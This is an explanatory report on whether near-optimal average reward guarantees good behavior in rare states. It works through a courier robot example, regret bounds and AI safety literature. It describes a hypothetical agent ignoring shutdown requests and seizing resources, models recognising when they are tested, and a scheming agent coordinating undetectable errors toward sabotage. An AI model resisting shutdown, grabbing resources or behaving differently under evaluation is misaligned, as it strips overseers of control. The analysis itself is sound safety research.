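# Near-optimal performance on typical inputs and behavior in rare, high-stakes states

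## The question and the basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more reward in future. Developers commonly judge the result by its average reward, and on many tasks a well-trained system comes close to the highest possible average. That average comes almost entirely from the situations the system usually encounters. Some situations that matter a great deal to people, such as an attempt to shut the system down or an opportunity to take control of money or computers, may occur very rarely or never in training.

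Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many simple models with an off switch, staying switched on is optimal for most of the goals an agent could have. Their theorems cover perfectly optimal agents, but trained agents fall short of that. The question is therefore what a nearly perfect score in common situations implies about behavior in rare ones.

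### A courier and its decision problem

This report uses one example throughout. A courier robot has one parcel to deliver per episode, where an episode is a single self-contained run of the task. It earns a reward of 1 if it delivers the parcel and 0 if it doesn't. In one episode in 100,000, an operator asks the robot to stop. Complying means earning 0 for that episode, while ignoring the request and delivering the parcel earns 1. The reward doesn't depend on why the operator asked, even though the operator may have seen a child in the road.

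In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision maker the "agent" and everything outside it the "environment". A state is a situation in which the agent must choose, and an action is one of its options there. The courier can be in one of two states, "no request" and "stop requested", and in each it can deliver or stop.

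A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of such a problem. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, build theirs from six parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted;
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state;
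- a discount factor;
- a starting distribution, which gives the probability of beginning in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The courier's starting distribution gives "no request" probability 0.99999 and "stop requested" probability 0.00001. In both states, the reward function gives 1 for delivering and 0 for stopping, and either action ends the episode.

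The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a delivery three steps away counts for 0.99³, or about 0.97, of its full value. The courier makes one decision and receives its reward immediately, so discounting makes no difference. Discounting matters a lot in longer problems, because an agent that shuts down loses all the reward it would have earned later, and γ determines how much that reward counts now.

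### Policies, value and regret

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action. For example, a compliant courier delivers when nobody objects and stops when the operator asks, while a defiant courier delivers in both states. A policy can also mix these behaviors, for instance by complying with 90 percent of requests to stop.

The value of a policy π from a state s is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it begins in s and follows π:

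V^π(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The compliant courier has value 1 from "no request" and value 0 from "stop requested". Weighting these values by the starting distribution gives an overall value of 0.99999. We write V* for the highest value that any policy achieves from a state. For the courier, V* is 1 from both states because it can always deliver.

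A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. A classical theorem, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), guarantees that a single policy is optimal from every starting state, so a perfect agent never has to accept worse performance from one state to do better from another. The defiant courier is optimal in this sense. Calling it optimal does not endorse its behavior, because optimality depends only on the reward function, and the courier's reward function leaves out the operator's reasons for asking.

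Regret is the expected reward that a policy loses compared with an optimal one. Averaged over the starting distribution ρ, it is V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ), a single number that doesn't show in which states the policy loses reward. The defiant courier has a regret of 0. The compliant courier has a regret of 0.00001, or one forgone delivery in 100,000 episodes. A clumsy courier that ignores every request but drops one ordinary parcel in a thousand has a regret of about 0.001, a hundred times that of the compliant courier.

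To see where, one needs the visitation distribution, which records how often a policy finds itself in each state. In the discounted form that Agarwal and colleagues use, a visit at step t counts γᵗ, and a factor of (1 − γ) in front makes the total over all states equal 1:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + …]

For one-decision episodes, a plain count per episode is easier to read. The courier is in "stop requested" an average of 0.00001 times per episode under every policy, because the request arrives by chance. In richer environments, the policy affects the count. For example, a courier that always takes the river path may never pass the operator.

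Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states instead of actions and leave out the factor (1 − γ). In their notation, the value of a policy is the sum over all states of the discounted number of visits to each state times the reward there. A state that the policy rarely visits therefore adds very little to the sum, whatever the agent does in it.

### The argument under examination

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

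1. Capable trained agents earn close to the highest available reward.
2. Such agents also choose close to optimally in situations where someone could shut them down or where they could gain resources.
3. For most goals, the optimal choice in those situations is to avoid shutdown or gain resources.
4. So capable trained agents will tend to avoid shutdown and gain resources.

The four-step argument is part of a larger case for worry about advanced AI. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) sets out that case in six claims taken from Joe Carlsmith: (1) powerful agentic systems will become feasible to build; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems with the intended aims will be much harder to make than systems with unintended aims that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the systems with unintended aims will seek power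 over humans; (5) this will scale up until humanity has lost control entirely; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The four-step argument bears only on the fourth claim. Its conclusion is also much weaker than catastrophe, because an agent that evades a single stop request satisfies it.

Premise 3 is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things, including power, help with a very wide range of final goals. Thorstad separates two claims that people often conflate when stating this idea. Goal Realization is the claim that, for many goals and situations, attaining certain things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realized. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would serve many of a person's goals. It does not follow that the person would rob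 a bank, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law.

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion is similar, since premise 3 is about what would be best for a goal and the conclusion is about what agents will do. But the worry about premise 2 differs from Thorstad's. The bank customer weighs several goals, while the courier has one reward function, which plainly favors defiance. It is still an open question whether training on 100,000 episodes would make the courier defy the one operator who objected.

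Premise 3 also has critics. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals and finds at least some truth in it, but allows that it may have limited predictive use. Premise 3 is true by construction in the courier example, so the example lets us examine premise 2 by itself.

Premise 1 is about reward, while premise 3 is about goals. The theorems treat a goal as a reward function that the agent maximizes. But a trained system may have learned a different aim that earned high reward in training, in which case "optimal" could mean optimal for the training reward or for that aim. In this report, it means optimal for the training reward unless otherwise stated.

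Premise 2 is the main point in dispute. An agent can be near-optimal on average or in every state, however rare. Premise 1 is normally about average performance, because training scores measure that, while premise 2 requires something closer to near-optimality in every state. Learning theory does not automatically guarantee the second kind of performance from the first. Agarwal and colleagues observe that supervised learning methods, the standard tools for fitting a function to examples, typically come with bounds on expected error under some distribution of inputs, not guarantees for all possible inputs. The proofs about power-seeking do not establish the link either. Turner and colleagues write that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are "rarely optimal", that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs, and that they expect the key conclusions to generalize.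 Premise 2 states one version of that expectation precisely enough to examine.

### Why ordinary testing may leave premise 2 open

Running the courier many times may not show whether it obeys stop requests, because the requests are so rare. An evaluator who runs 1,000 ordinary episodes has about a 1 percent chance of seeing at least one. With 100,000 episodes the chance is about 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes roughly 300,000. Compliant and defiant couriers produce identical records until a request occurs, and then the defiant courier gets the better score.

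Developers of language models have the same problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test can miss a failure because its queries differ in kind from real ones. Jones and colleagues stress that a test can also miss a failure when both sets of queries come from the same distribution, because deployment involves so many more queries that it includes cases the test never sampled.

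The most thorough attempt to test on ordinary inputs comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a candidate model write the next reply. Automated graders counted misbehavior in the replies. Across several releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates the researchers later measured in real use, which is good forecasting by the field's standards. But for new kinds of misbehavior, the researchers set the detection threshold at about 0.003 percent of traffic. The courier's stop requests make up 0.001 percent of its episodes, so a courier that defied every one of them would still fall below that threshold. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once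 in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a far more common behavior, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering may remove. They are less hopeful about risks that come with new abilities, because old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger them. One example is a chance to gain resources through a tool that earlier models lacked.

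Statistical methods can partly make up for a small sample. Jones and colleagues put each query to a model many times, measured how often it produced the unwanted behavior, and extrapolated from the queries with the highest rates. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also applied the method to power-seeking actions. This kind of extrapolation needs some sign of the behavior in the queries already tested, and a courier's flawless deliveries when nobody objects give no sign of what it would do if somebody did.

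*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to estimate the probability of rare behavior. The method steers sampling toward increasingly severe responses in stages and tracks how probable each stage is, so that one tiny probability can be calculated as a product of moderate ones. An estimate can take as few as 200 evaluations. The method works on behaviors that vary by degree, such as the very long and very repetitive output studied in the paper, because the search can then move toward more extreme responses step by step. The probabilities are based on an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

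Instead of waiting for a stop request, an evaluator could stage one and watch the response. Developers run such tests, which are hard to replace for rare events, but models can often tell that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own behavior as tests or real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the records from every kind of traditional evaluation and 5.38 percent of those from real conversations. In 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, the model mentioned unprompted in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018 percent of samples from real use. In MDP terms, a staged request that the agent can recognize as staged is a different state from a real one, so a policy can assign different actions to the two.

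## Near-optimal on average and near-optimal in every state

Whether a near-optimal agent must choose well in rare states, as premise 2 requires, depends on what "near-optimal" means. The term has two senses, both based on the loss V*(s) − V^π(s), the expected reward that policy π gives up from state s onward. One limits the average loss over the agent's usual starting states, and the other limits the loss in every state.

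### The two definitions

A policy is near-optimal on average if its regret from the starting distribution ρ is at most ε, a small number that the evaluator picks:

V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ) ≤ ε

A policy is near-optimal in every state if its loss is at most ε from each state, however rare:

V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε for all s

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use the second definition, with a strict inequality, to prove results about agents that do not resist shutdown.

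With ε = 0.01, both couriers are near-optimal on average, since the compliant courier's regret is 0.00001 and the defiant courier's is 0. But from "stop requested" the compliant courier has value 0, while V* is 1. That loss of 1 is a hundred times ε, so only the defiant courier is near-optimal in every state.

The clumsy courier also passes both tests, since it loses 0.001 from "no request" and nothing from "stop requested". It meets the stricter standard and the compliant courier doesn't, even though the compliant courier has the lower average regret.

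Near-optimality in every state implies near-optimality on average for any starting distribution, because an average of losses that are each at most ε is also at most ε. The converse is false, as the compliant courier shows. For perfect optimality, the two definitions differ only for states with zero starting probability. Losses are never negative, so an average of 0 requires a loss of 0 in every state with a positive starting probability. A courier with zero regret must therefore defy the operator, even though requests are rare, but this no longer follows if the evaluator tolerates a small average loss.

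Kakade and Langford (2002) observed in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that average value, as a training objective, is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". In one of their examples, an agent moves between two states, and learning in the first makes it stay there more often. The share of time it spends in the second falls from 20 percent to as little as one part in 10 million. Progress stalls short of the optimum because the agent hardly ever visits the state where it still has something to learn.

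They propose starting training episodes from a more even spread of states. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, adds that this could be especially useful if the chosen distribution includes the states where good performance matters most. If half of the courier's training episodes began with a stop request, complying would lower the average reward per episode by 0.5 instead of 0.00001. The average would then depend heavily on how the courier responds to these rare requests, but the reward would still favor delivery, so the extra practice would teach the courier to defy them.

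Guarantees for every state are much harder to obtain. Suppose an agent estimates the value of each state under its current policy and then switches to the actions that look best. Kakade and Langford cite a standard bound for this procedure. If the largest error in any state is ε, the new policy's value in each state is at most 2γε/(1 − γ) below the old policy's. They scale values to lie between 0 and the maximum reward, so with a maximum reward of 1, all values lie between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.99 and the largest error is 0.01, the bound allows a fall of 1.98, which exceeds that range and so guarantees nothing. To use the bound, the agent would also have to know its largest error across all states, including those it has never visited. Agarwal and colleagues describe a long line of work that tries to replace this largest error with an average one.

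### From a limit on loss to a limit on single choices

If a policy is near-optimal in every state, no single action it takes can lose much expected reward. The proof uses the values of individual actions. Q^π(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Q*(s, a) is the expected reward from taking a in s and then acting optimally. The action gap of a in s, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), is the expected reward lost by taking a when all later actions are optimal. When the operator asks the courier to stop, stopping has a gap of 1 and delivering has a gap of 0.

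Let π(s) be the action that the policy takes in s. The proof has three steps.

1. Following π from s means taking π(s) and then continuing with π, so V^π(s) = Q^π(s, π(s)).
2. After the first action, optimal behavior earns at least as much as π does, so Q^π(s, π(s)) ≤ Q*(s, π(s)).
3. Together these give V^π(s) ≤ Q*(s, π(s)). Since V^π(s) is at least V*(s) − ε, Q*(s, π(s)) is too, and the gap V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)) is at most ε.

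The proof does not depend on how often s occurs. It therefore establishes the claim that Premise 2 relies on, that an agent that is near-optimal in every state makes a near-optimal choice when somebody tries to shut it down, even if that happens only once.

If the policy chooses at random among actions, the same argument limits the average gap of its choices to ε, so an action with gap Δ can have a probability of at most ε/Δ. With ε = 0.01, a courier could comply with up to 1 percent of stop requests and still be near-optimal in every state.

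The converse does not hold, because small gaps can add up. The loss from a state is the gap of the action taken there plus γ times the expected loss from the next state. If every gap is at most ε, the total loss is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an agent whose every action is within 0.01 of the best could have a total loss of 1.

Near-optimality in every state also leaves some choices open. Suppose one parcel earns 0.005 instead of 1. Stopping for the operator then reduces the courier's return by 0.005, within the allowance of 0.01, so the courier can comply or defy and be near-optimal either way. Similarly, if the courier's discount factor is 0.999 per second, a requested five-second pause before an ordinary delivery reduces its return by about 0.005. The courier can pause or refuse, but it cannot abandon the delivery and remain near-optimal.

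The action gap measures how much reward a choice gives up, not what is at stake for people. A child in the road is in the same danger whether the parcel is worth 1 or 0.005. If the parcel is worth 1, near-optimality in every state requires the courier to drive on at least 99 percent of the time. If it is worth 0.005, the courier may either stop or drive on. The operator has no assurance in either case that the courier will stop.

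### Criteria between the average and the worst case

Researchers have also defined criteria that take more notice of rare failures than an average does without limiting the loss in every state.

One option is to require near-optimality with high probability, meaning that for a state drawn at random from some distribution, the chance of a loss above ε is at most δ. The compliant courier meets this requirement for any δ of 0.00001 or more. The requirement does not limit the size of the loss in the exceptional states. A limit on average regret does cap the loss in a state of known frequency, though the cap may be loose.

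A policy can choose correctly almost always and still do badly on average. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) proves a version of this for an agent that is unsure which of two environments it is in. Always choosing "switch" is optimal in the likely environment but heavily penalized in the unlikely one. If the penalty is large enough, choosing actions at random does better on average because it incurs the penalty only half as often. If the unlikely environment has a 1 percent probability, this happens when the penalty is more than 99 times the ordinary reward.

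Another approach is to count mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) call a step bad if the value of the agent's current policy, measured from its current state, is more than ε below V*. A learning algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Complying with a stop request counts as a bad step because the values are compared from the state where the request arrives, not from the start of the episode. But the PAC-MDP criterion doesn't limit when bad steps happen or how bad each one is.

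The permitted number of bad steps can also be very large. For the R-MAX algorithm, Strehl and colleagues give a bound of S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The courier has two of each and makes one decision at a time, so γ can be 0. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 8 million bad steps. At one request per 100,000 episodes, a courier could comply with every request for 800 billion episodes before using up those steps. Strehl and colleagues note that such bounds may be pessimistic, and a real learner would probably start defying requests far sooner. The bound still rules out a courier that complies forever.

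Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object that a limit on total regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In their example, a medical system with the best possible regret bound could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients, as long as such cases became steadily rarer. Limiting only the number of mistakes larger than a fixed ε still allows an algorithm to lose ε/2 forever. Their alternative, Uniform-PAC, limits the number of mistakes larger than ε for every value of ε at once.

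However, Dann and colleagues measure each episode's loss from the starting distribution. By this measure, the compliant courier loses 0.00001 in every episode, including those in which the operator intervenes, so an episode counts as a mistake only when ε is below 0.00001. For a problem of the courier's size, their own algorithm's bound is roughly 4/ε² episodes, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. When ε is near 0.00001, the bound is about 40 billion episodes, which would contain some 400,000 stop requests.

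Finance and engineering often use tail measures, which depend only on the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the worst 1 percent of its episodes, the compliant courier earns 0.999 on average, because only one in a thousand of those episodes contains a request. It trails the defiant courier by 0.001 and remains near-optimal at ε = 0.01. In the worst 0.001 percent, it earns 0 and trails by 1. A tail measure therefore detects a rare event only if α is small enough to match the event's probability.

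*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) studies a version of reinforcement learning that applies CVaR at each step, along with the extreme case, Worst Path reinforcement learning, in which only the worst possible sequence of events counts. One of its proofs uses a problem with two actions. The first always leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The second leads there with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, with no reward. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, the first action has an expected value of 99, and repeating the second until it works has an expected value of about 98.9. The worst-path value is 99 for the first action and 0 for the second, because the second could fail forever.

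Tail measures, often recommended for safety, define a bad outcome by its reward. By that definition, the courier's bad outcome is the missed delivery, so a CVaR criterion strict enough to register one episode in 100,000 would push the courier harder toward ignoring the operator. The same caution applies to minimax regret, which minimizes the largest regret over all environments.

### The same distinction in game theory

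Game theorists faced a similar problem. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A strategy specifies an action for every situation that could arise, but payoffs depend only on the situations that do arise. A Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't require a player's plans for other situations to be best responses there. Those plans matter only because they can deter other players from deviating, as a threat to retaliate does. Subgame perfection requires each player's plan to be a best response to the others' plans after every possible history of play, including histories that never occur.

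If the chance of a stop request were exactly 0, a courier that planned to comply with one would lose nothing, so its plan would pass the Nash test. The plan would fail subgame perfection, because complying would lower the courier's payoff by 1 if a request ever came.

Approximate equilibria also raise the question of when to measure a player's possible gain from abandoning a plan. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 2009), a reprint of a 1980 paper, considers firms that are content to get close to their best responses. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. Radner measured the gain as it looks before play begins. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002)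 proposes measuring it when the player would depart from the plan.

They compare the two tests in a repeated prisoners' dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other loses 1. Suppose the players play 51 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9, and each plans to cooperate until somebody defects and to defect from then on.

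- Defecting in the last round earns 3 instead of 2. The gain of 1 is 50 rounds away at the start, so it is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.
- Defecting one round earlier also gains 1 immediately, but it gives up the 2 that cooperation would have earned in the last round, worth 1.8 at that point. The player loses overall, and defecting even earlier is worse.

Judged from the start, no change of plan gains a player more than about 0.005, so the cooperative plans pass Radner's test at ε = 0.01. In the last round, though, defecting gains a player 1, so the plans fail the test of Mailath and colleagues. Under that test, both players must defect in the last round. Cooperating in round 50 then cannot win cooperation in round 51, so they must defect in round 50 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For any ε below 1, constant defection is the only plan that passes this test, leaving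 aside plans in which players occasionally cooperate at random.

Seen from the start, the decision in the last round has a weight of only about 0.005 because that round, though certain to come, is distant. The courier's stop request would come immediately but is so improbable that its weight is about 0.00001. Radner's test and average regret both multiply the loss from a bad choice by this weight, while the test at the moment of decision and near-optimality in every state leave it out. Myerson and Reny's *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* takes an intermediate position for games with infinitely many possible signals and actions. It requires each player to be within ε of the best response after every signal with positive probability, except for a set of very unlikely ones. The courier's stop request could fall within that exception.

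Mailath and colleagues prove that in any finite game, if players do not randomize, the two tests give the same result once ε is small enough. ε must be below 0.005 in the example and below 0.00001 for the courier. In games without a last round, the results can differ however small ε is. They give the example of a prize that grows as fast as the players discount the future. A player who waits too long to claim it always loses a substantial amount as measured at that time, but the loss as measured from the start shrinks toward zero the later it occurs.

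Which test better describes real players depends on how they came to play as they do. Mailath and colleagues consider players whom an evolutionary process has selected for their high payoffs. They expect such a process to act on payoffs measured from the start, which counts against their own concept. Training on average reward is a similar selection process, and it puts almost no pressure on the courier to improve its response to the operator. By contrast, a player that calculates the consequences of each move would notice the gain of 1 when the last round came, and Mailath and colleagues ask why it would then settle for less than the best response. Similarly, a courier that worked out its options after hearing the operator's request would see that it could gain a whole delivery by driving on.

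## What good average performance implies about one rare decision

A limit on average regret restricts what an agent can do in a single state, but the restriction weakens as the state becomes rarer. The exact relationship comes from the performance difference lemma, which splits a policy's regret into the losses from its individual choices.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford proved the lemma in their 2002 paper, and Agarwal and colleagues state it in the following form. For any two policies π and π′ and any starting state s₀,

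V^π(s₀) − V^π′(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A^π′(s, a)

The average covers states weighted by π's visitation distribution d^π, and the actions π takes in them. The advantage A^π′(s, a) = Q^π′(s, a) − V^π′(s) measures how much better it is to take action a in state s and then follow π′ than to follow π′ from s onward.

Now let π′ be an optimal policy. No action has a positive advantage over optimal behavior, and the advantage of a is simply its action gap with a minus sign. Averaging over the usual starting states and reversing the signs gives

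V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d^π(s) × gap(s)

where gap(s) is the average gap of the actions that π takes in s. For tasks that end, without discounting, the formula is simpler. If n(s) is the average number of times per episode that the agent finds itself in s, then

regret = Σ n(s) × gap(s)

The agent's expected total reward is V* minus the expected sum of its actions' gaps. This follows from tracking the reward the agent has already earned plus the most it can still expect to earn. This figure starts at V*. On average, an optimal action leaves it unchanged, and an action with a gap of 0.2 lowers it by 0.2. At the end of the episode nothing is left to earn, so the figure equals the agent's total reward. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) gives an algebraic version of the argument. The difference between two policies' values equals a term for the current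 action plus γ times the same difference at the next state, and substituting this equation into itself repeatedly produces the sum.

The compliant courier's regret has one term, 0.00001 visits times a gap of 1. The sum weights each state's gap by the agent's own visits to that state, so a state the agent avoids altogether adds nothing to its regret.

### The bound on a single choice

No gap is negative, so no term in the sum can exceed the total. If regret is at most ε, then n(s) × gap(s) is at most ε for every state. An agent that reaches s with probability p per episode is there at least p times on average, and therefore

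gap(s) ≤ ε/p

The discounted form is d(s) × gap(s) ≤ (1 − γ)ε.

For the courier, p is 0.00001, so with ε = 0.01 the bound on the gap is 1,000. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no choice could have a gap above 1, and the bound rules nothing out. It would restrict the courier only if stop requests came in more than one episode in 100, or if the courier's regret were known to be below 0.00001.

The result changes if the reward function penalizes ignoring a request by L. Delivering after a request then earns 1 − L, while stopping still earns 0. For any L above 1, stopping is better and defiance has a gap of L − 1. A courier that always defies loses 0.00001 × (L − 1) per episode, which exceeds 0.01 once L is above 1,001. More generally, a near-optimal courier can defy at most a fraction 1,000/(L − 1) of requests.

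| Penalty for ignoring a request | Better choice | Loss from the wrong choice | What regret of at most 0.01 requires after a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | deliver | 1 | nothing |
| 101 | stop | 100 | nothing |
| 1,001 | stop | 1,000 | nothing (the exact limit) |
| 10,001 | stop | 10,000 | stop at least 90 percent of the time |
| 100,001 | stop | 100,000 | stop at least 99 percent of the time |

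The request is equally rare in every row, but its effect on average performance depends on its frequency multiplied by the reward at stake. Losses elsewhere use up part of the allowance. A courier that already loses 0.001 to dropped parcels has 0.009 left, which lowers the threshold for L from 1,001 to 901.

The same arithmetic applies to an opportunity. Suppose that in one episode in 100,000 the courier finds the depot's accounts unlocked and can credit itself with 10,000 deliveries. If it ignored the accounts and delivered its parcel, its reward would be 9,999 lower in that episode. That averages to about 0.1 per episode, ten times the allowed regret of 0.01. To stay within that limit, the courier would have to take the credits at least about 90 percent of the time. In this case premise 2 does follow from average performance, because the reward is large enough to outweigh its rarity.

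However, ε in these formulas is the true expected regret, which an evaluator rarely knows. If L is 100,001, a courier that ignores every request has a true regret of 1, as bad as never delivering anything. An ordinary test would probably miss this, because it would be unlikely to include a request. An evaluator who has not thought of the unlocked accounts will also compare the courier with a best possible score of about 1, when the real optimum is about 1.1. They will therefore judge an honest courier to be nearly perfect, although it is well short of near-optimal in the lemma's sense.

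### How the horizon affects rarity

An event that is rare at each step can be common over the period that an agent's objective covers. For example, suppose a courier works continuously instead of in episodes and earns 1 per step until somebody switches it off. Each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a request to shut down permanently. A courier that always refuses has a value of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

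With γ = 0.99, refusing is worth 100 and complying about 99.9, so the compliant agent is within 0.1 percent of the optimum. With γ = 0.99999, refusing is worth 100,000 and complying about 50,000, because the request now has an even chance of arriving before discounting makes the remaining reward negligible. Requests are as frequent per step as before, but complying with them is now far from optimal. We can therefore infer a great deal about how a long-horizon agent responds to shutdown from its good average performance.

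The limiting case is an objective that counts all times equally, the long-run average reward per step. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, give the lemma for this setting, weighting each state by the long-run share of time a policy spends there. Like most work on the topic, the paper assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, which rules out permanent shutdown. Without this assumption, the compliant courier would eventually switch off for good, so its long-run average reward would be 0, compared with 1 for a courier that refuses.

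### Stakes in the objective and stakes for people

The lemma measures stakes only by the action gap in the training reward, not by the harm a wrong choice does to people, which the reward may not reflect.

For the courier, the product of frequency and gap is 0.00001 whether or not there is a child in the road. So a near-optimal courier won't necessarily handle the request well just because so much depends on it.

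A developer can try to align the two kinds of stakes by adding the penalty L, and the table shows how large L must be before good average performance requires compliance. But the penalty must apply to the right event. A penalty for ignoring operators doesn't protect a child whom no operator has seen. A large penalty for something trivial, such as scratched paint, would restrict the courier just as tightly as an equally large penalty for running somebody over.

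The distinction also affects how to read premise 2. A tighter bound on regret pushes the agent toward whichever behavior the training reward favors, whether that is defying people or obeying them. A loose bound permits either, so a good average score is not enough to deduce either that the agent will seek power or that it is safe.

### Errors that many rare states share

The lemma limits the total weighted loss over all states, so an agent cannot make serious mistakes in many rare states if their combined probability is high. With ε = 0.01 and gaps of 1, the agent can choose wrongly in at most 1 percent of episodes.

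A small share of episodes may still include every situation of a particular kind. Suppose that stop requests come in 1,000 varieties, including shouts, text messages, hand signals and a red button, and that each variety occurs in one episode in 100,000. Together they make up 1 percent of episodes. A courier that complies with all of them has a regret of 0.01 and just passes. So does a courier that ignores them all but drops one ordinary parcel in 100. You cannot tell from their regret that the first courier's errors all have the same cause while the second's are scattered at random. A learned policy is unlikely to contain a separate rule for each of the 1,000 kinds of request, so errors with a common cause are a realistic possibility.

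*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats rare errors as a central problem even when average performance is good. It sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The argument relies on training the agent by debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides the winner. If the training works, the agent answers wrongly in at most a fraction ε of cases. But the remaining errors may be the ones the judges cannot detect, and a scheming agent could coordinate them toward one harmful result, such as a false research paper.

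Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as damaging as possible, and ask whether the agent can make enough errors to cause a disaster. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions in a session and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It makes about ten bad actions on average, so the safety argument works only if sabotage would require many more than ten. To stop errors from accumulating, the developers run the agent in a datacenter with no outside connection and reset it after each session. Buhl and colleagues point out that this may fail, since copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

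Human judges may make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about minor ones, in which case the errors left after training would mostly be harmless. This is plausible for blatant misconduct, such as deleting a colleague's data, but less so for subtle deception, where the most harmful errors could be the hardest to spot. Either way, it is an additional assumption about which errors remain, and it doesn't follow from a bound on their average rate.

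### States that training never visits

An evaluator may know an agent's average gap from optimal performance over a training distribution of states and want to bound it over a different target distribution. The distribution mismatch coefficient measures how much the guarantee weakens between the two. It is the largest ratio of any state's frequency in the target distribution to its frequency in the training distribution. Because the gap is never negative, its average over the target distribution is at most this coefficient times its average over the training distribution.

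If the target consists entirely of stop requests, the courier's coefficient is 1/0.00001, or 100,000. Multiplying this by 0.01 gives 1,000, which matches the ε/p bound. If half of the training episodes began with a request, the coefficient would be 2 and the bound 0.02. If training starts are spread evenly over all states, the coefficient is at most the number of states, as Xiao notes. The coefficient is finite only if every state with nonzero probability under the target also has nonzero probability in training. If the courier never meets a request in training, the ratio's denominator is 0 and the coefficient is infinite.

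An agent's own behavior can create such gaps in coverage. Suppose the courier first chooses between the high street, where the operator stands, and a river path that floods once in 200 episodes. Always taking the river path gives an average regret of 0.005 per episode, so the courier is near-optimal at ε = 0.01. It never meets the operator, so its policy for responding to requests has no effect on its regret.

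Agarwal and colleagues use the coefficient to study policy gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small adjustments, each in the direction that raises average reward fastest. In the simplest case, where the policy has one adjustable number for each action in each state, the size of the adjustment to a choice is proportional to how often the agent visits that state. When the courier always takes the high street, the adjustment to its response to a request is about 100,000 times smaller than the adjustment to an ordinary delivery, and on the river path it is zero.

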